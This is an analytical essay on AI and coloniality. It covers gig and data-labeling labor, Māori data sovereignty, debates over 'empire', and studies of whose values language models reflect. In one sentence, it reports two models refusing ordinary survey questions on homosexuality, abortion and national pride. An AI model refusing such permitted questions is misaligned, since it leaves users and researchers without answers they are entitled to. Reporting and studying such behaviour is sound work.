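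Drivers resisted in several ways. Kejo turned down food deliveries for a week until the app sent him passengers instead. Others used unauthorized apps that faked their location so they appeared to be working while they rested. They also won concessions. Gojek now charges parking fees to customers instead of drivers at some malls and offices. In 2018 a drivers' association threatened to strike during the Asian Games, and the transport ministry gave motorcycle taxis legal recognition.

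Pay remained in dispute despite these gains. Thousands of drivers went on strike in Jakarta in August 2024, according to the International Trade Union Confederation's *Indonesia* (2025). The Jakarta Post's opinion piece *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers* (April 2026) criticizes the fact that drivers are still "partners" with no minimum wage, and uses the language of digital colonialism. The colonial label fits this case least well, because although foreign investors helped finance Gojek, an Indonesian founded it, and the informal work it organizes is older than the app. The case is better evidence that workers managed by an algorithm can still bargain.

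### Māori language data in Aotearoa New Zealand

The colonial history is clearest in the fourth story, Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some teachers beat pupils for speaking te reo, the Māori language. Māori later moved to the cities in large numbers, and within a generation the share who spoke te reo fell from 90% to 12%.

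Te Hiku Media is a nonprofit Māori radio station in the far north of Aotearoa (New Zealand). Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who run it, wanted to transcribe recordings of elders, but few people knew te reo, the Māori language, well enough to do it by hand. Speech recognition could help, but training it normally requires transcripts, which they lacked. Instead, they wrote sentences that covered the sounds of te reo and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do. A $5,000 prize went to the community group with the most recordings. In ten days about 2,500 people produced 310 hours of speech, and Te Hiku used it to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. The first version was 86% accurate. By September 2024 accuracy had reached 92%, better than similar attempts by large technology companies, according to Waatea News' *Peter Lucas Jones ranked with AI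 elite* (2024).

Jones and Mahelona refused to put their archive on Facebook or YouTube, because the companies could then have used it as they liked. "Data is the last frontier of colonization," Mahelona says. He says that building language services from Māori speech and selling them to Māori is like taking their land and selling it back to them. Te Hiku's license lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values, keep to what contributors consented to and pass any benefit back to the Māori people.

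In 2022 no other organization had used the license, and nobody knew whether it was enforceable. Other peoples may also find it hard to repeat what Te Hiku did. Te reo resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, so existing tools worked fairly well, and the Māori population is large enough to provide both recordings and data scientists. Even Te Hiku expects to need the big companies to make te reo work on every phone.

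### Bad jobs and worse alternatives

Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale AI, defended data labeling in 2019 as a better job than pulling a rickshaw. Some of the evidence supports him. Fuentes could earn as much on Appen as in a call center while managing her illness at home, and she told Hao she had survived because of the platform. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms* puts her income from Appen and similar sites at $200 to $300 a month, when Colombia's monthly minimum wage was $209.

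Venezuela's own minimum wage is a misleading benchmark that makes Scale's pay look even better. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela* puts that wage at $1.48 a month, which a worker earning Scale's average would have made in under two hours. But the minimum wage was so low that people marched against hunger, and half the population had turned to informal work. Informal workers' earnings would be a fairer benchmark, but neither source gives them.

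Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the EthicsLab in Cape Town, thinks that data workers in Kenya need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but also that their jobs often bring income and opportunity where there is little else. Agnieszka Piotrowska, who reports their conversation in Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), calls the situation "neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence". The company DignifAI fits this description. Its staff must read racist and homophobic texts, but it offers them psychological support and training. One former teacher from Venezuela became a project supervisor there within months, according to Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024).

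Critics answer that a job can beat every alternative and still be exploitative. Someone who charges a lost traveler his life savings for water also leaves him better off. On this view, exploitation depends on who sets the terms, and Posada says the platforms "make the rules of the game". Appen can suspend an account along with any money still in it. It did this to Fuentes by mistake, and she pleaded for months to get the account back. When workers in North Africa fought a steep pay cut, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests", according to screenshots and eight of the workers. This treatment would be unfair at any wage, so it is stronger evidence of exploitation than the pay is.

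Hao uses another standard in Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI*, where she discusses Kenyans who earned a few dollars an hour sorting violent and sexual text for OpenAI's content filter. She sees no real reason why they earn so little while researchers on the same models receive millions, and she calls this "the logic of empire". This argument is less convincing because companies compete for a small number of researchers and can choose among many labelers, which would produce a wide gap in pay even if nobody believed that some people were superior to others.

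It is harder to say what would improve the terms. Posada warns that platforms can leave any country that becomes expensive, so he wants international regulation. Companies that advertise ethical data work also face pressure to cut costs, and some lowered wages during the pandemic, when clients cut budgets and labor was plentiful. A defender of the platforms could use the same facts to argue that a higher minimum wage in one country would put its workers out of work.

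Exploitation also doesn't have to be colonial. British rulers in Kenya used taxes and land seizures to push Africans into wage labor, whereas the platforms found Venezuelans who were already desperate because of an economic collapse. Florian Schmidt, who studies the industry, called the timing "a freak coincidence".

### Slobodian's objections to "empire"

Hao made a larger claim in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which is mainly about OpenAI. In the prologue, published online as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she writes that "empires" is the only metaphor she has found that fits the leading AI companies, though she again denies that they are as violent as historical empires. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), she gave four parallels: the companies take resources they don't own, exploit labor, control what researchers find out about AI, and claim that they must win because otherwise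 a worse empire will. Hao (2025) has corrected the book's claim that a proposed Google data center in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. The true ratio is about 1.05; the error came from a government document that gave the wrong units.

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, admires the book but thinks the word "empire" explains little. In *Digital Bandung*, his 2026 essay for The Ideas Letter, he accepts that the word can stir people to action. But he doubts that a new label helps anyone understand the problem, since poor countries were already afraid of offending foreign companies in the age of Firestone's rubber plantations in Liberia. Governments can also still censor technology companies, block them or force them to obey.

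Slobodian thinks critics also misunderstand real empires when they imagine total control from the center. Empires usually saved money by ruling through local people. He borrows the word "comprador" for these middlemen, who sourced goods for the colonizers or governed on their behalf. He also rejects a simple division between technology companies and the users they plunder. Users get real pleasure from their phones, and more than half of Americans own shares in big technology companies, often through pensions. He would call such people "digital creoles", who are exploited but also benefit.

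Slobodian's last objection concerns the remedy. Hao likes to end speeches with the line "when people rise, empires fall". Slobodian replies that empires fall for many reasons and that their most natural successor is the nation-state. His title recalls the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where newly independent Asian and African countries met, and he wants governments to cooperate similarly on technology.

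Hao's best answer on corporate power is the East India Company, which shows that a company can be an empire. In Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), Hao points out that the company controlled much of India with the Crown's backing before Britain took over, and she sees Silicon Valley and the American government using each other in the same way. But unlike OpenAI, the East India Company had an army and collected taxes. Slobodian regards the company-state as a form that later empires abandoned.

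Hao gives a stronger reply in her 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute. Politicians and businesspeople often describe poor countries as "data rich", as if data could secure them a place in the AI industry. Hao argues that these countries have little to offer except data, minerals and cheap labor because colonial rule deprived them of economic growth. This causal claim answers the charge that the colonial comparison explains nothing, since a theory of multinational companies alone would not explain why some countries bargain from such a weak position. But it supports "coloniality" better than "empire". It also needs proof country by country, and in Venezuela's case Hao herself blames falling oil prices and dependence on oil.

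The point about middlemen helps Hao, because if empires ruled through local people, Gojek being Indonesian does not by itself defeat the comparison. But those middlemen, or compradors, served a foreign power, so Hao would have to show that control or profit goes abroad. She can show this for Sama, a San Francisco company that hired Kenyans to do OpenAI's work, but not for Vumacam.

Hao does not fully answer the points about pleasure and investment returns. She writes that the benefits of generative AI mostly go to those at the top, but this does not explain why so many people choose to use it, including the Kenyans and Nigerians in Oyemike and colleagues' survey. Slobodian, however, limits his point about shares to the Global North. It is therefore an argument against treating every internet user as colonized, and it does not excuse Appen's treatment of Fuentes.

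They are closer on remedies than the slogan suggests. In the prologue of *Empire of AI*, Hao asks governments for privacy rules and asks human rights groups to press for minimum wages for data labelers. Posada's call for international regulation would need the kind of cooperation Slobodian envisions. But Hao prefers small AI systems controlled by the communities that use them, as at Te Hiku. For Māori, a nation-state is not an obvious successor to empire, because New Zealand's government inherited the colony and did not make te reo an official language until 1987. Tahu Kukutai, a cofounder of the Māori data sovereignty network, sees control of data as part of a long tradition of resistance to colonizers, the nation-state and now technology companies.

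## Whose values AI is aligned with

Te Hiku Media can decide who uses its recordings because it collected them itself. Few communities have that much say over the values of the AI systems they use. Mohamed and colleagues raised this problem in a short passage on AI safety, a field that tries to close the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. They ask whose values and goals the system represents, and who has the power to build them in.

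Iason Gabriel of DeepMind took up the same question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which separates the technical problem of making a system follow certain values from the moral problem of choosing them. A system could learn its values by watching people instead of following written principles, but someone would still have to choose which people. Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not end the disagreement. Even a company that had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building it into AI would mean imposing it. Gabriel warns that doing this with a powerful technology could lead to forms of domination. In a footnote, he cites Mohamed and colleagues among those who worry that such domination is already happening.

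Gabriel would look instead for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Human rights are one candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all produced justifications for them. But he concedes that a global consensus on AI may be some way off. In a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, the largest share came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in the debate.

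### Varshney's case against company alignment

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM, argues that earlier decolonial work on AI overlooked moral absolutism, by which he means treating one moral outlook as correct everywhere and leaving no room for others. Colonial rulers changed the morals of the people they ruled, and he thinks the companies that align language models are already doing the same. He considers this part of the coloniality of knowledge.

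Varshney first argues that access matters because when a company keeps its model closed, customers can use it over the internet but cannot retrain it, so the company sets the model's values for everyone. He dismisses OpenAI's customizable "GPTs" as superficial. He contrasts these with UlizaLlama, which the organization Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili.

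Varshney also objects to the values themselves. He writes that companies start from Western moral philosophy, which looks for actions or ideals that are right for everyone. He asks to whom a model is supposed to be "helpful" and "harmless." The workers who rate a model's answers have to apply the company's values instead of their own, or risk losing their pay. He even objects that Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He quotes Gabriel's warning with approval but rejects the common ground that Gabriel hoped to build on.

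His last complaint is that companies align models through explicit instructions, whereas Hindu tradition teaches morality mainly through stories, and other societies have used masks, sculpture and rhythm. A system limited to explicit instructions leaves out the moral knowledge these forms carry.

The complaint about access is the strongest, because it holds whatever one thinks of the values. The claim that universal ethics is Western is weaker, since Varshney himself describes precolonial Indian schools that judged actions by duty or by consequences, and notes that some other colonized traditions also sought universal theories. He also admits that researchers do not yet know how to turn the metaphors in stories into something a model can learn from.

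### Four requirements and the doctor's lie

Varshney sets four requirements for decolonial alignment:

1. The model must be open enough for developers to tune it to their users' norms and to local regulation.
2. Nobody should assume that values are universal. They should come from the communities that will use the model, and should depend on context and relationships.
3. People must be able to express values in forms other than commandments.
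4. The methods must be cheap and accessible enough for those communities to use.

Varshney explains the fourth with a story from the Mahabharata, an Indian epic. Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal people, asks the royal archery teacher Drona for lessons. Drona refuses, so the boy teaches himself in front of a statue of Drona and becomes the best archer in the world. Drona then demands the boy's right thumb as a fee. Varshney concludes that open knowledge is worth little if people must give up too much to use it.

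The second requirement is based on viśeṣa-dharma, a Hindu idea of duty that depends on a person's position, relationships and circumstances. Hindu thought also has common duties, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, and viśeṣa-dharma adapts these to each situation. For example, a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock.

In Varshney's design, a community would express its values in small add-ons to an open model. The add-ons are made by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to it. A public library would hold the add-ons, and a controller would choose among them according to the situation. A hospital's add-on might permit the doctor's lie while a bank's did not.

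Varshney's argument suits his employer, IBM, which belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models. He discloses this connection, which does not make his argument wrong.

### Relativism and local minorities

If right and wrong depend on context, it is hard to call any community's values mistaken. Varshney responds to this objection in a few sentences. He cites an argument that open models add negligible risk, then says that decoloniality means dismantling such paternalistic worries. This response may answer outsiders who want to keep control of a model, but it does not help people whose own neighbors might misuse it.

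He has a better reply in the common duties, because they rule some things out. But "do not harm" and "tell the truth" are close to the harmlessness and honesty that he criticizes in company models, and the doctor's case shows that context can override them. Much of his disagreement with the companies is therefore about who may grant exceptions, and the patient might not agree with the one the doctor makes.

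Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, have reason to fear duties that depend on social position. Varshney reports the view that Hindu moral philosophy is best ignored because of caste oppression and patriarchal texts. He answers, quoting another writer, that caste and gender can be separated from Hinduism today. He may be right, but he does not require a community to separate them before it tunes a model. Even the story of Ekalavya can be read as one of oppression within a society, since the man who takes the boy's thumb is not a foreign colonizer.

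Varshney also admits that proponents of Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism and legislation. He calls this a perversion and presents his own work as its opposite. Still, a nationalist group with an open model and a modest budget could plausibly meet all four requirements, because they don't determine who speaks for a community.

Gabriel denies that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI behaves there, and he would allow limits on oppressive practices even where most people support them. There is some evidence that reflecting cultural differences can conflict with protecting human rights. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Zhou and others that checked models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional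 rights charters. Models less aligned with Western populations gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers were more likely to conflict with human rights.

It seems most defensible to require AI to respect basic rights everywhere and let its other values vary locally. This would not settle much in daily use, though, because, as Gabriel points out, the most widely supported rights protect against harm and give little guidance on which goals to pursue.

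### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Varshney was writing about the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies have since changed how they describe their aims. Anthropic has replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains the company's reasons because Anthropic thinks models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* states that it plays a crucial role in training, and it acknowledges external reviewers and lists several Claude models as authors. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that puts acting well in a specific context ahead of ethical theory. In that passage, Anthropic hopes that people "across ethical traditions" would find Claude's conduct sensible and "culturally savvy".

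OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In August 2025, it reported that it had collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide and revised the document after internal reviews. It wrote that no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, but that a model's defaults are powerful. OpenAI later called the Model Spec an evolving document and said it was investing in more public feedback of this kind.

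These statements partly answer the charge of absolutism. Anthropic's stress on context resembles viśeṣa-dharma, although the constitution also has hard constraints that Claude's ethics must stay within. Much less has changed about who has control. The thousand people OpenAI consulted would amount to about five per country if spread evenly, and the company decided what to do with their answers. According to a press report quoted by Currier (2026), Anthropic's talks with religious groups began with Catholic institutions, and the company plans to widen them. Both companies work from written guidance, so Varshney's point about form still applies.

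### Advice to users in ten countries

Stated aims may not match what models do. In April 2026, Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child with aging parents gets a job offer abroad. The prompts, in English or machine translation, covered users in Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan.

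Two other AI models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for local opinion on the same scale, taken from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at +1.85, and was +0.82 in India. In Japan, the advice was more collectivist than local opinion (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan.

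Eight of the audit's ten dilemmas have a doubtful anchor, because the survey questions used for them are about other topics in the official World Values Survey questionnaire. For the woman's career, the audit uses question 75 to measure views on gender roles, but that question is about confidence in universities. The question used for divorce is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, the one for obedience is about whether men make better business executives, and the one for deference to authority is about confidence in the government. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalog entry for the American data, labels this last question the same way. Only the question on religion matches.

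Some of the anchor values are also implausible. On both marriage dilemmas, Nigeria's is 1.00 and Japan's is 5.00. Given how the audit describes its scale, this would mean that every Nigerian respondent chose one extreme answer and every Japanese respondent chose the opposite one.

This matters most for the contrast between Nigeria and Japan. Adding the published anchors back to the gaps gives the average score of the advice, about 3.9 for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan. The models therefore advised the two groups in much the same way, and nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from the anchors. The same calculation gives about 3.0 for India, the middle of the scale. Both the ranking of countries and the explanation about Japanese stereotypes are therefore unreliable.

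The finding that the advice generally favors personal choice is more credible, because it does not depend on the survey. One of the AI judges scored how strongly the advice favored personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. But AI judges may have the same leaning, and most of the dilemmas come from someone who already wants to go against their family.

### Twelve models on a cultural map

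In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad asked models the survey questions directly and used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes according to ten survey answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal freedom and tolerance.

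The twelve models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi3-Mini, Gemma2-2B, three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the Chinese Yi-6B, and the Arabic-trained AceGPT-7B. Two could not be placed because Llama refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused questions about national pride. The other ten, including all four Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half.

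Nguyen and Ahmad then checked how steady the answers were. They repeated each question ten times with the same wording, and also asked it under 30 differently worded introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. σ_seed is the spread of one model's answers when only chance varies, σ_prompt is the spread when the introduction varies, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.2 through chance and by 0.7 with the introduction, while the models' average answers vary by 0.6. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.7) / 0.6 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models.

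Of 117 model-question pairs, 49 had a ratio above 1. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distances between actual countries, but moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.11. The count of 49 is somewhat harsh, because adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper limit. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual formula for independent errors, would give 1.2 instead of 1.5 in the example.

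The models' shared lean can still be real, because the ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from each other, not from people. Suppose every model rates the acceptability of divorce at 8 or 9 out of 10, while people in a given country average 4. The models barely differ, so a little noise pushes the ratio above 1, but all of them are far from local opinion. Mistral started 3.66 units into the self-expressive half, so even a move of 2.41 units straight toward the other half would have left it there. The noise does undermine claims such as "this model is closer to Sweden than to Canada".

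The cause of the lean is less clear. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, and they suspect that the test itself contributes. Nine of the twelve models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. If the lean also appears in other languages, it would complicate Varshney's account, because Chinese models and open models share it. A community can change an open model's values, but open models start out with values no less uniform than those of closed ones.

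### Naming a country in the prompt

As a simpler fix, users could tell the model where they live. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), using 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages and for 13 countries. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the spread of answers in the country, before and after adding a sentence naming the country. The table shows how much each sentence narrowed the gap, with a minus sign where the gap grew.

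| Model | Gap before | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | about 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Telling a model "I am from X" hardly brings its answers closer to public opinion in that country. Asking it to predict how people there would answer works best for three of the four models, which suggests that these models contain more information about local opinion than their answers reflect when a user only mentions a country. Even then, most of the gap remains, and part of it could never close because a single answer cannot match a population of people who disagree. The gains were largest on questions about religion, while questions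 about trust in institutions remained difficult.

Writing in the local language doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Jeripity Venkata kept the country fixed and switched from English to the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. This comparison does not depend on the faulty anchors. Eren and colleagues had more success with software that automatically searches for a better prompt, which beat handwritten country prompts in most of their tests.

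Users also may not want a closer match. A Jordanian woman who asks about leaving her marriage may not want the average Jordanian's opinion, and giving it to her would favor the local majority's view. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether models should adapt in this way.

They also tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais moved slightly in the wrong direction. This is only weak evidence against Varshney, because Jais and YandexGPT were small models, and training a model on a language doesn't let the speakers of that language choose the model's values. None of these studies tested a model that a community had tuned to values it had chosen.
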